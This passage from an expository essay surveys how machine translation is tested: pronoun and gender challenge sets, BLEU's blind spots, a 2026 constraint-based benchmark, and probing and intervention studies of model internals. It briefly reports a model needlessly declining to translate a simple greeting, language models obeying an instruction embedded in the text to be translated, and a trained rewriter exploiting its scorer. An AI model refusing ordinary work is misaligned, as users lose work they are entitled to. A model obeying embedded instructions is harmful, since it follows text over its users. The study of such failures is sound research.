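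The fairest way to score such a test is to give credit only when a system gets both sentences of a pair right. A program that always writes *ils* gets half the sentences right but none of the pairs. A program that guesses by coin toss for each sentence would get a quarter of the pairs right on average, and its chance of getting ten pairs in a row is about one in a million.

In July 2016, Google Translate, Bing and Yandex all translated "they" as the masculine *ils*, even in "The girls sang a song and they danced", where no men are mentioned. Davis found no English sentence that made any of these programs produce a feminine plural pronoun. A wrong pronoun in a Winograd schema was therefore weak evidence about inference at the time, because the programs also failed when there was nothing to infer. Always choosing the masculine was a sensible default, since French also uses it for mixed groups.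 A good test needs easy control sentences to detect this kind of failure.

By January 2020 the programs had improved slightly. Davis (2020) tested 37 pairs and found that Google Translate got both sentences right in 3 of them and DeepL in 4, fewer than expected from random guessing. In nearly all the other pairs, each program used the same pronoun in both sentences. Scored by sentence instead of by pair, each program chose the right pronoun in about 40 of 74 sentences, which would have looked like a modest success.

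The order of the names also affected the results. In one schema, two men did better or worse than two women on a test "because they had studied so hard". DeepL used the masculine *ils* in both versions. When Davis swapped the men and the women, it got both versions right. The swap doesn't change the reasoning required, so the correct answers probably did not come from reasoning about who had studied.

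A pronoun test can also go wrong because the target language allows more than one acceptable answer. Spanish and Italian speakers often leave the pronoun out, which avoids the choice. Hebrew and Arabic speakers often use a masculine pronoun for women. In *Pronoun Translation in English-French Machine Translation* (2018), annotators agreed that *ils* was ungrammatical for a single named entity referred to as "they" in English, but hesitated to mark it wrong because French speakers sometimes say it.

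### Where BLEU barely moved

Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017), in *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, wrote 108 short English sentences whose natural French translations have a different structure. Three bilingual judges answered one yes-or-no question about each translation, such as whether the verb agreed with its subject, and ignored all other errors. The BLEU scores come from the 2014 news test.

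| System | BLEU | Challenge items correct |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 34.2 | 31% |
| Phrase-based, with extra French text | 36.5 | 32% |
| Neural, same data as the first system | 36.9 | 53% |
| Google Translate, December 2016 | not reported | 68% |

Extra French text raised the phrase-based system's BLEU score by 2.3 points but its accuracy on the challenge set by only 1 percentage point. The neural system scored only 0.4 BLEU points higher than the improved phrase-based system, but its accuracy on the challenge set was 21 percentage points higher. The size of this 21-point gap depends partly on how the team chose the sentences, because they used their knowledge of phrase-based systems' weaknesses.

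Many of the items test grammar, but some of the errors change the meaning. The French for "John misses Mary" is *Mary manque à John*, with the names in the opposite order. A translation that keeps the English order means that Mary misses John. All four systems failed all three sentences of this type. Google Translate also applied some rules inconsistently. French uses the equivalent of "I brushed myself the teeth", and the system produced this structure in the first and third person but not in the second.

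Isabelle and Kuhn (2018), in *A Challenge Set for French → English Machine Translation*, extended the method to 506 French sentences, 199 of which test difficult grammatical words such as prepositions.

Small sets like these depend heavily on which sentences the researchers think of. Müller, Rios and colleagues (2018) instead extracted 12,000 examples automatically from film and television subtitles for *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation*. The set has 4,000 examples each of "it" translated into German as *er* (masculine), *sie* (feminine) and *es* (neuter). In one example, "It could get tangled in your hair" follows a sentence about a bat. The German word for bat, *Fledermaus*, is feminine, so the translation should begin with *Sie*.

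In this contrastive test, the systems scored existing translations instead of producing their own. For each example, the team took the human translation and made two copies with the wrong pronouns. Each system calculated the probability of all three versions, using the same kind of formula as in training, and passed if it gave the human version the highest probability. The table compares a system that saw one sentence at a time with the best of the systems that also saw the previous sentence.

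| | One sentence | With context |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, 2017 news | 23.0 | 24.2 |
| BLEU, 2018 news | 33.7 | 34.1 |
| BLEU, pronoun examples | 19.4 | 20.1 |
| Correct pronoun preferred, all examples | 44% | 60% |
| Examples with *es* | 85% | 87% |
| Examples with *er* | 17% | 45% |
| Examples with *sie* | 31% | 48% |

Even on the pronoun examples, BLEU rose by only 0.7 points. If those sentences average ten words, correcting the pronoun in 16% of them changes less than 2% of the words. BLEU can therefore stay almost the same while a system gets much better at something that affects the meaning of many sentences.

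In 80% of the examples, the noun was in an earlier sentence, which the one-sentence system never saw, so its 44% score is not evidence that it was bad at inference. It mostly defaulted to *es*, the most common of the three pronouns in its training data. When the noun was more than three sentences back, it scored 67%, because *es* happened to be correct in three quarters of those examples.

The 60% may also overstate what the better system could do. During the test, it received the correct German translation of the previous sentence. In one example, the speakers ask about a door, say it won't open, and then ask whether it is locked. The previous German sentence already begins with *Sie*, so a system could repeat the pronoun without connecting it to the door. Müller and colleagues also caution that a system that ranks the right version above two wrong ones might still produce something else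 when it translates.

### Gender, word senses and shortcuts

A similar test uses languages in which words for occupations have masculine and feminine forms. In 2019, Stanovsky and colleagues built WinoMT, a set of English sentences that each mention two people and include a pronoun that shows the sex of one of them. They had systems translate the sentences into eight languages, including French, Russian and Arabic. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports that the systems regularly chose the gender that fitted a stereotype about the occupation.

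A system can pass WinoMT without working out whom the pronoun refers to. *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation* (2023) describes a sentence with a driver and a hairdresser, in which "she" refers to the driver. The original system made both occupations masculine in French. After further training to reduce bias, it made both feminine. WinoMT counts this as correct because the driver is now *la conductrice*, and the change to the hairdresser doesn't affect the score. The system may have matched every occupation to the pronoun's gender.

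Emelin and Sennrich built Wino-X in 2021 to apply the same idea to objects, such as a shovel (feminine in German) and a rake (masculine). *Evaluating and Improving the Coreference Capabilities of Machine Translation Models* (2023) lists 3,774 Wino-X items for German, 2,988 for French and 2,238 for Russian. Translation systems from 2021 did badly and wrongly chose the masculine more often than the feminine, even for objects.

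Wino-X takes its sentences from WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 English problems that crowdworkers wrote in the style of Winograd's example. Researchers built this larger collection because neural networks were solving the original challenge. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025) recounts that the networks could do so after further training on related data, without much progress in common-sense reasoning. WinoGrande also proved easier for language models than its designers had expected.

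Translating a test can also introduce a shortcut. In one English item, the possible answers are "beans" and "meat", and the verb fits both. The machine-translated Estonian version has a singular verb that fits only "meat", so a system could use the grammar to answer correctly without knowing anything about cooking.

Word-sense tests such as DiBiMT use ambiguous words instead of pronouns. Each sentence points to one sense, and the translation has to use a word for that sense. The test is fair only if the text contains enough information to identify the sense. Zouhar and colleagues told contributors to the *Last Translation Benchmark* not to submit "We looked for a match", but accepted a version that began by saying the speakers wanted to start a fire. Tests of gender also need enough context. *FairTranslate* (2025) lists three French translations of "nurse": masculine *infirmier*, feminine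 *infirmière* and an inclusive form, *infirmier.ière*. If the English gives no clue, a wrong guess about the nurse's sex is not a failure of comprehension, though a system that always guesses the same way may still be biased.

The results up to 2023 come from systems that much stronger ones have since replaced. They are now mainly useful for showing how to design a test and how a test can give misleading results.

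### Test suites for current systems

Researchers can add their own challenge sets, called test suites, to WMT's yearly evaluation. The organisers mix a suite's source texts with the ordinary test, developers translate everything, and the suite's designers grade the translations of their own texts however they like. WMT (2026) explains that suites are needed because serious flaws in otherwise fluent output can become "hidden in the average". From 2026, designers could give each text its own prompt and use language models to help write or grade a suite.

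In six test suites from 2025, leading systems still had trouble with non-standard text, complex sentences and specialist terms, and with gender in certain language pairs. Kocmi and colleagues also report notable improvements from the most advanced language models, including in some specialist fields.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *HardMTBench*, tested 22 systems in both directions on 10,000 pairs of Chinese and English texts from 12 fields. On financial texts, a language-model judge gave the systems an average of 92.0 out of 100, yet only 58.5% of the expected technical terms appeared in their translations. The systems had the most difficulty with history texts, where their average score was 75.7 and 44.8% of the expected terms appeared.

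The program that checked the terms looked for one particular translation of each, so it counted correct alternatives as misses, as BLEU would. We therefore can't conclude that the 41.5% of financial terms it counted as misses were all wrong. The problem is clearer in the education texts, which the judge gave 90.3 even though only 49.5% of the terms matched, perhaps because ordinary vocabulary allows more alternatives. Translations can get a high overall grade even when many of their terms differ from the expected ones, and someone who knows the field would have to check how many of those terms are mistakes.

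### Small changes and invented content

Another kind of test is to change the input slightly and see how the translation changes. In 2018, Belinkov and Bisk showed that misspellings and scrambled letters, which people can often read past, badly damaged the output of neural systems of the time. This is only indirect evidence about comprehension, because many systems split words into pieces and a typing error changes the pieces. A system may therefore fail simply because it doesn't recognize the word. Changes that keep every word correctly spelled, like swapping the men and women in a Winograd schema, provide better evidence.

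Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, trained a language model to reword English texts from WMT so that they were harder to translate. The model wrote several versions of each text and was rewarded for those that a quality estimation model predicted would be translated badly, as long as they stayed grammatical and close to the original in meaning and length. The average quality score for translations into Italian fell from 0.63 for the original texts to 0.48 for the rewrites. When the team asked the untrained version of the same model for harder texts, the score was 0.64, about the same as for the originals.

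The rewrites had fewer grammatical errors than the originals, 1.4 per text compared with 3.5, so bad grammar doesn't explain the drop. Informal phrases such as "low key", "dead set" and "real deal" became some of the most common word pairs. With too much training, the model wrote "high high" 1,965 times, which shows how easily it could exploit a weakness in the scoring. The team therefore also had people rate translations into German, and the raters also found the translations of the rewrites clearly worse. The study shows that fluent rewording could make the translation systems NLLB and Helsinki translate worse, but both are much weaker than current large language models, so it doesn't show how often rewording would have the same effect on the best systems.

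Translation systems sometimes produce text with little or no connection to the source, which researchers call hallucination. In one item from the *Last Translation Benchmark*, a classical Telugu poem describes people who fail to lift a great bow and run away. GPT-5.4 Mini's version in modern Telugu was about a forest and mountains. In another item, someone asks "What's your name?" in Sandawe, a language of Tanzania. One system translated this into Arabic as a question about whether the listener had seen the rabbit, while Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to translate it and recommended consulting experts.

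Zouhar and colleagues labeled 223 of the benchmark's items, or about 6%, "irrelevant", a category that overlaps with hallucination. That share isn't an estimate of how often systems hallucinate, because a language model assigned most of the labels and contributors had looked for failures on purpose. The Telugu and Sandawe examples both involve languages or styles with little training text. A fluent but invented translation is more dangerous than a refusal for readers who can't check the source, because they may believe it.

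Large language models can also go wrong by treating the text as an instruction. One item to be translated from English into French is the sentence "I hate trees!" with a note in brackets that the target language should be Japanese. Most of the language models wrote Japanese, while Google Translate translated the note into French along with the rest. The language models had evidently interpreted the note but were wrong to obey it, so this failure is better evidence about whose instructions a system follows than about whether it can read English.

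### The Last Translation Benchmark

The first version of the *Last Translation Benchmark* contains 3,456 items in 109 languages. Contributors submitted them between May and September 1, 2026. About 73% are translated into English, and 95% are text, averaging 20 words. The rest use images, audio or video. Another contributor who knew the languages reviewed each item and checked that an expert translator could translate it correctly from the same information.

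Each item has an average of 1.8 rules. A language model checks each rule separately, and the translation must satisfy all of them. This makes checking much easier than translating. A model that wouldn't notice by itself that a nurse has the wrong gender can still check the nurse's gender when a rule requires it.

In the item about "two new nurses" who share a men's world record, for example, the reader has to infer from the record that the nurses are men. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote *sestry*, the plural of the usual Czech word for a female nurse, which the rule forbids. The human translator wrote *zdravotníci*, "health workers". The systems also translated "men's" correctly, so each produced a Czech sentence in which female nurses hold a men's record.

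This item resembles half of a Winograd schema. A system that always used masculine nouns would pass it without making any inference. It would fail a second sentence about a women's record, because the nurses would then have to be women.

The next table gives results for the 911 text items the team selected for evaluation. Gemma 4, a language model with publicly available weights, checked the translations against the rules. It also graded them separately from 0 to 100, without being given the rules. The last column shows chrF scores against the human translation.

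| Translator | Items passed | Grade without rules | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human contributor | 99.1% | 78.3 | (reference) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.7% | 83.4 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 87.3 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.0% | 84.8 | 52.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 18.0% | 80.2 | 50.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.7% | 80.4 | 50.9 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 14.8% | 83.1 | 48.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.4% | 77.5 | 49.0 |
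| Google Translate | 2.9% | 61.8 | 46.6 |
| Lara | 2.3% | 71.0 | 48.1 |

Without the rules, Gemma 4 graded translations from six of these systems above the human translations, although all six systems failed most of the items. Overlap with the reference was not much more informative. Qwen 3.7 Plus and Lara, a commercial translation system, differed by only 0.4 points on chrF, but Qwen passed more than six times as many items.

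Pass rates depended somewhat on which model did the checking. Across six checking models, Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate ranged from 37% to 44% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 28% to 36%. The checkers largely agreed on how to rank the systems, though, and Zouhar and colleagues found that the checkers' rankings were much closer to human judgement than rankings from general grades were.

The pass rates don't directly measure how well systems translate in ordinary use. An item could usually enter the benchmark only if at most two of ten systems passed it, so those systems' average pass rate on such items can't exceed 20%, however well they translate everything else. A system that was right 99.9% of the time could still fail every item in a benchmark built from its mistakes. Contributors made about ten attempts, on average, before they had an item they could submit.

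The condition applied only to the systems that contributors saw while they were writing. Nineteen of the 29 systems in the full results, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.7 Plus, were not among them. These systems still failed at least about four fifths of the items, although no one had looked specifically for their mistakes, so the systems share many weaknesses.

The published scores don't include GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, the newer models that LLM judges rated highly in the *Hy-MT3* tests, so 44% isn't necessarily the limit of what systems can do now.

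The items also test many abilities. The most common labels are metaphor (1,082 items), cultural references (986) and words with several meanings (946). Some items mainly require knowledge that a fluent adult might lack, such as recent French slang in which *mon pain*, "my bread", means "my crush". Others are puzzles, such as producing a German sentence without vowels.

A few items require thinking about what the sentence is for. The Italian *Come si dice formaggio in inglese?* asks for the English word for *formaggio*, which is "cheese". Most systems translated it as "How do you say cheese in English?", a question that contains its own answer. Measuring behavioural understanding would require a separate score for the items that need inference, not a single pass rate over all the items.

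Translating the same source into several languages can help show where a failure comes from. In one item, a Hindi speaker says two things are practically the same, using an idiom that literally means "a difference of nineteen and twenty". Claude Haiku 4.5 translated the numbers literally into both English and Czech. It more likely missed the Hindi idiom than lacked suitable words in both target languages.

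### Asking questions about the translation

Readers of a translation that keeps the meaning should be able to answer the same questions as readers of the original. To test this, someone writes questions about the source text, and a person or program that sees only the translation answers them. Answers that differ from those based on the source text suggest that the translation has lost or changed part of the meaning.

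In the committee example, the translation that reversed the meaning got a higher BLEU score than the correct one. The answer to "Did the committee approve the budget?" is "yes" according to the translation with the reversed meaning and "no" according to the correct one. The correct translation's synonym and different word order don't affect the answer.

Two methods from 2025, AskQE and TREQA, use language models to write and answer the questions. AskQE uses another system to translate the output back into the source language, then compares answers based on the source with answers based on this back-translation. This lets people who don't know the target language see what may have gone wrong. TREQA is designed for whole paragraphs, where it is hard to tell from a single grade which information the translation kept.

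The result depends on which questions are asked. "When did the committee meet?" would not detect a missing "not". The model that answers the questions may also correct an error instead of exposing it. Asked whether the Czech nurses are men or women, a model could infer from the men's record that they are men, even though the translation calls them *sestry*. The information would have survived in a sense, but a Czech reader would still see a mistake. Translating the output back into English would hide the error completely, because "nurses" shows no gender.

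Question answering works best for checking facts that a reader needs, such as who did what, when, and how much. It can miss problems of tone or grammar, and a wrong answer may come from an error in the question-answering model rather than in the translation.

### Failures, slips and people

People can fail such items too. A tired translator might write *sestry* out of habit, but we would not usually say they can't understand the sentence, especially if they correct it as soon as a colleague mentions the men's record.

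The 99.1% in the table doesn't show how often people mistranslate, because an item could enter the benchmark only if it had a human translation that passed. For a fair comparison, other translators would need to translate the same texts without the rules and with normal working time. They would probably make some of the same mistakes.

Zouhar and colleagues tested whether systems can correct their mistakes with help. When language models saw the rules before translating, their average pass rate rose from 7.3% to 89.8%, so they could usually write an acceptable translation. However, many of the rules contain the answer, such as that "babka" means a pastry here, so passing with them requires little inference. The models rarely identified the difficulty without being told, and when they had to write their own rules first, their pass rate rose only to 13.0%.

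It would be more informative to give the system a hint that points to the problem but leaves the inference to it, such as telling it to think about whether the nurses are men or women. If it then chose the right noun, the first mistake would look more like a slip. If it still wrote *sestry*, or changed its answer when the names or word order changed, that would suggest it could not reliably make the inference.

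## Looking for representations of meaning inside the systems

A system translating the sentence about filling a glass from a jug could choose the right German pronoun in at least two ways. It might keep an internal record of which vessel ended up full, or it might rely on a pattern in its training text, such as how often "glass" occurs near "full". Both methods produce the same translation, and no set of test sentences can rule out every such pattern.

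Researchers can also examine how a system computes its translations. A neural network turns each word into a list of numbers, and a series of layers then updates each list using the lists for other words. These lists are the network's internal states. If a translation depends on a representation of meaning, some part of these states should stay roughly the same when the same meaning is expressed in different words or another language, and altering that part should change the meaning of the translation.

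### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the text, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's internal states. The network stays fixed during this training. If the probe does much better on new examples than it would by always giving the most common answer, the states contain information about the property.

However, the network may not use that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that it could be left over from earlier processing. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on BERT, a network that predicts words from their context. They removed everything a linear probe could use to detect a property from BERT's final states, then measured how well it still predicted words. As a control, they removed an equal amount of information at random.

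| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe detected the start of a phrase well, given that always choosing the more common answer would score only 59%. Removing that information did not make BERT worse at predicting words, but in this test BERT could see the word it had to predict, which made the task easy. With the word hidden, the same removal lowered its accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, so BERT may use phrase boundaries slightly at that stage, or may use them mainly in earlier layers.

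Probes can mislead in other ways. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) discusses the risk that a complex probe computes a property that the network never uses. Conversely, *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a failed probe is poor evidence that the information is absent.

The removal step in Elazar and colleagues' study is an intervention, in which researchers change a network's internal state and observe the effect on the output. Other interventions include patching, which copies a state from one run of the network into another, and steering, which adds a chosen list of numbers to the states. Interventions give better evidence than probes about what a network uses, but they still need controls because almost any large enough disturbance will damage the output.

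### BLEU and sentence meaning in older systems

Three studies from 2017 and 2018 examined translation networks trained on sentence pairs. Their results are directly relevant to the headline BLEU scores of those years, but they don't carry over to large language models.

Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, trained probes to identify parts of speech. When they changed an Arabic-to-English network to read words letter by letter, its BLEU score rose from 24.7 to 28.4. The probe's accuracy, which indicates how much grammatical information the network represents, also rose, from 89.6% to 95.4%.

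In two other comparisons, higher BLEU scores went with worse probe results. Adding a second layer to an Arabic-to-Hebrew network raised BLEU by 1.1 points, but the probe did worse on the second layer's states than on the first's. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that higher layers deal more with meaning, though they didn't test meaning. They also trained a network to reproduce its Arabic input, a task that takes little grammar. It got a very high BLEU score, but its states were less useful for identifying parts of speech than those of the translation networks.

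Cífka and Bojar (2018), in *Are BLEU and Meaning Representation in Opposition?*, studied representations of whole sentences. In the standard design of the time, the decoder used the encoder's states for all the source words each time it produced a word, through a mechanism called attention, so no single list of numbers represented the sentence. They therefore built versions in which the whole sentence had to pass through one fixed-length list.

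Some versions used the encoder's final state, or took the average or maximum of its states across all the words. Others had several attention heads, each computing its own weighted average of the states. In a design called compound attention, the decoder could choose among these averages as it wrote each word.

They trained some versions on 57 million English–Czech sentence pairs and others on 410,000 English–German pairs. Then they tested the lists for English sentences on tasks that depend on meaning. Ten were classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. In seven more, they compared the similarity of two lists with human ratings of how similar the sentences were. They also checked whether paraphrases had similar lists, for example by testing whether the nearest match to an image caption was another caption of the same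 image. The table shows six of the English–Czech versions.

| Design | BLEU | Classification accuracy | Correlation with similarity ratings | Caption matched correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compound attention, 8 heads | 18.4 | 70.0% | 0.36 | 4.6% |
| Compound attention, 4 heads | 17.1 | 70.8% | 0.39 | 5.2% |
| Final state, available at every step | 15.5 | 74.4% | 0.60 | 16.1% |
| Compound attention, 1 head | 14.8 | 73.4% | 0.54 | 11.5% |
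| Final state, available only at the start | 10.8 | 73.2% | 0.60 | 14.6% |
| Maximum of all states | 5.4 | 73.0% | 0.60 | 16.3% |

The version with the worst translations had one of the best sentence representations. Across the Czech versions, the correlation between BLEU and the measures of meaning averaged −0.57. The German results showed the same pattern less strongly. Human judges ranked the translations in much the same order as BLEU did, so BLEU's flaws don't explain this pattern. Excluding ties, they preferred the eight-head version in 79% of its comparisons and the version in the last row in 3%.

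Cífka and Bojar speculate that a network able to follow the source superficially will do so, and will use its capacity to reproduce the reference's exact words. Their more specific explanation is that the heads tended to divide the sentence into segments of roughly equal length, one per head. If a paraphrase turns an active sentence into a passive one, the subject and object change places, so different heads handle them and the information ends up in different parts of the list. Two sentences with the same meaning can then look dissimilar even if both lists contain everything the decoder needs.

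The figures fit this explanation. Systems with more heads tended to have higher BLEU scores (a correlation of 0.87 for Czech) and worse scores on the measures of meaning (−0.81 on average). Among the five Czech systems with one head or none, the negative relation between BLEU and the meaning scores largely disappears. BLEU's correlation there is about 0.6 with classification accuracy and −0.2 with the similarity results, although five systems are too few to establish much.

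The tasks were also an imperfect test of meaning. Averaging standard lists for the individual words gave 75.8% classification accuracy, better than any of the translation networks. That method should not outscore the networks on a demanding test of sentence meaning, because it ignores word order and can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". The network with the highest Czech BLEU score, 22.2, used ordinary attention, so it had no single list for the whole sentence that could be tested.

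Poliak, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *On the Evaluation of Semantic Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation*, tested particular kinds of inference. They trained networks to translate English into Arabic, Spanish, Chinese or German, then trained a classifier to decide from the encoder's states for two English sentences whether the second followed from the first. For example, "Sara adopted Jill, she wanted a child" does not imply that Jill wanted a child.

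| Kind of inference | Translation networks' states | Always giving the commonest answer | Network trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom a pronoun refers to | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Whether a substituted phrase keeps the meaning | 54–56% | 57% | 81% |
| Properties of participants, such as acting on purpose | 72–74% | 65% | 81% |

The pronoun result is no better than guessing, and translation programs also did poorly on Winograd schemas at the time. It may be weak evidence about translation networks in particular, since the network trained for the task failed as well and there were only about 2,000 training examples. The better result for participants' properties is also doubtful. Poliak and colleagues report from related work that a model given only the second sentence of each pair did even better, so the classifier may have relied on patterns in how the sentences were written.

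### Concepts shared across languages

Researchers have used interventions on large language models to test whether a concept has the same internal representation in different languages. In *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), Dumas, Wendler and colleagues gave the 32-layer model Llama 2 7B five examples of translated words, followed by a new word to translate. In the first run, the model had to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and in the second, the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. The team copied the state at the end of the first prompt into the second run, one layer at a time.

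When they copied a state from one of the first 12 layers, the model still produced "lemon" in Chinese. States from the next few layers made it produce "lemon" in Italian, so they changed the language but not the concept. States from about layer 16 onwards made it produce "book" in Italian. The output language therefore reached that position in earlier layers than the concept did.

This order doesn't show that the concept is independent of the source language, because the model might use a separate route for each pair of languages. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for "book" from prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and replaced the state for "lemon" with the average. If each language had its own code for "book", averaging should have garbled the meaning. Instead, the model gave the Chinese word for "book" a higher probability than it did with the state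 from a single prompt. Averaging across different prompts in the same pair of languages produced no such increase.

The team found the same improvement in several other models, including the much larger Llama 2 70B. Llama 2 7B could also define a concept from its averaged state, about as well as when given the word. But these were simple concepts such as "book", and the team did not test words tied to one language, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods.

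Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of it from 30 million "features", components that often respond to one recognisable concept. They used the copy to form hypotheses about how the model worked, then tested them by intervening in the original.

In one case, the model had to complete a sentence with the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese. The team picked out 27 features in the groups that seemed to work across languages, and 20 were active in all three languages. Only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three prompts.

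The team then changed one part of the task at a time. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was using. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" made it give the opposite of "hot" in each language, and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. The synonym features had to be about six times as strong as in an ordinary prompt, so the experiment is better evidence that they can control the answer than of how much they normally do.

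Lindsey and colleagues tested how general such features are by comparing those active on a paragraph with those active on its translation. In the middle layers, a paragraph and its translation shared many more features than unrelated paragraphs did, while features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese.

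English still served as a kind of default output. But *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found shared representations even in models trained without a dominant language, so English's role does not mean that the shared features are simply English ones.

### Interventions on whole sentences

Translating single words avoids most of what makes translation hard. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) studied sentences in 20 translation directions between English and ten other languages. Attention heads are components of these models that move information between words, and the researchers looked for the heads that matter most.

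They gave each model five example translations and a sentence to translate, then spoiled the examples by either putting the translations in a mixture of languages or replacing them with unrelated sentences in the right language. They then restored the normal output of one head at a time and measured how much the probability of the correct next word recovered. They found two small groups of heads, one related to the target language and the other to matching the source's meaning. Of the heads in Gemma 3 12B that ranked in the top 5% for either, only 13% ranked in the top 5% for both.

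Steering about 1% of the heads for each job made the model translate without any instruction or examples, about as well as when it was told to translate. Removing those heads did much more damage than removing random ones. When the model translated from English, removing the language heads made it mix languages within a sentence. When it translated into English, removing the meaning heads made it produce English that translated the source poorly.

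The steering lists for matching meaning also worked when they came from a different pair of languages, except when the target was a language the model handled badly, such as Wolof. This is good evidence that the model uses much the same procedure for many language pairs, but weaker evidence about how it represents a particular sentence. Lasnier and colleagues averaged each list over many sentences, so a list can contain something like the instruction "keep the meaning", but not the content of a single sentence, such as that a committee rejected a budget.

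Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, looked for attention heads that respond to the content of the source. They measured the probability the model gave to a correct translation after reading the matching source sentence and after reading an unrelated one, then estimated how much each head contributed to the difference. The most widely shared heads were among the top 20 contributors in all 56 translation directions among eight languages.

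The team disabled the ten heads that helped most with each target language. BLEU fell about twice as much as when they disabled random heads from the same layers. The models also became worse at answering multiple-choice questions in a single language, which suggests that translation relies on some heads that the models also use for other tasks. The effect on grammar tests was smaller.

In another experiment, they gave models extra training in Xhosa, a language of South Africa. One version of each model trained on paired Xhosa and English sentences. The other trained on unpaired text, 80% of it Xhosa and the rest English, French and German. These are the BLEU scores for Xhosa to English:

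| Model | Before | Unpaired text | Paired sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.84 | 24.81 | 24.88 |
| TinyAya 3B | 23.46 | 26.64 | 27.80 |

Training on unpaired text gave Llama 99% of the gain it got from training on paired sentences, and gave TinyAya 73%. If the models translated mainly by memorising matching Xhosa and English phrases, text without translations should have helped much less. But both models could already translate before this training, possibly having learned from translations in their original training text. The result is therefore about improving an existing ability, and Brinton and colleagues do not claim that a model could learn to translate without seeing any translations.

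They also found that BLEU scores were largely predictable from the two languages separately. The sum of an effect for the source language and an effect for the target language accounted for 93% of the variation in Llama's scores and 88% in those of Aya 23 8B. We would expect this pattern if every translation passed through a common representation. It could also come partly from BLEU itself, since scores vary by language even for human translators, and changing the target language affected the scores far more than changing the source.

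### From shared concepts to inference

These experiments show that some internal states of large language models represent a concept in much the same way whichever language expresses it, and that those states affect the output. This makes it unlikely that the models translate only by matching phrases between particular pairs of languages. It is also a reason to expect correct translations in language pairs and wordings that were rare in training.

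How often such states determine a translation is much less certain. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases to present. A model can also use several methods at once. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first activated features for Texas. Replacing these with features for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. But the team also found a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside this two-step one.

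Control is also harder over longer stretches of text. In *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), shifting a model's states in the direction of a concept changed the odds of the next word as expected, but was not enough to reliably control whole generated passages. Apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in 2024, these intervention studies used open models, mostly far weaker than the systems that led the 2026 translation rankings.

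A shared representation of "glass" and "full" is also not enough for the inference that the jug sentence requires. Researchers could test for that inference by patching. They would take a system that correctly translates both "until it was full" and "until it was empty", and copy a state from the second run into the first. If the pronoun changed from *es* (the glass) to *er* (the jug) while "full" stayed the same, the state would probably carry information about which object the pronoun refers to. If the same state also changed the system's answer to a question in French about which vessel was meant, the effect would be hard to dismiss as a learned pattern of German grammar, though it would not settle whether the system understands in the stronger sense.

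Examining a system's internal states could also help explain its failures, such as the Czech translations in which female nurses hold a men's world record. Researchers might use a probe and find that the states identify the nurses as men, which would mean the system made the inference but did not use it when choosing the noun. If they found no such information using several well-designed probes, the system more likely never connected the record with the nurses' sex.

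## Whether translating well requires understanding

If translating well requires understanding, then a system that translates well must understand. Critics of machine translation used to share the assumption that good translation requires understanding, and because they held that computers lacked it, they expected computers to go on translating badly. As translations improved, the same assumption became a reason to think the systems understood. A critic could then accept that the systems understand to some degree, or argue that a good translation doesn't show understanding.

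### The box in the pen

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960) imagined a story in which a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." Any reader of English sees at once that "pen" here means a playpen, but Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same.

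Bar-Hillel thought the program would fail even if it could read a whole paragraph or book, because the text wouldn't say that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. Warren Weaver, an early promoter of machine translation, had suggested in 1949 that a computer could settle an ambiguous word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for readers who already know about the world. Nearby words can even mislead. A program that treats "inkstand" as a sign of the writing tool gets "The pen was in the inkstand" right but "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

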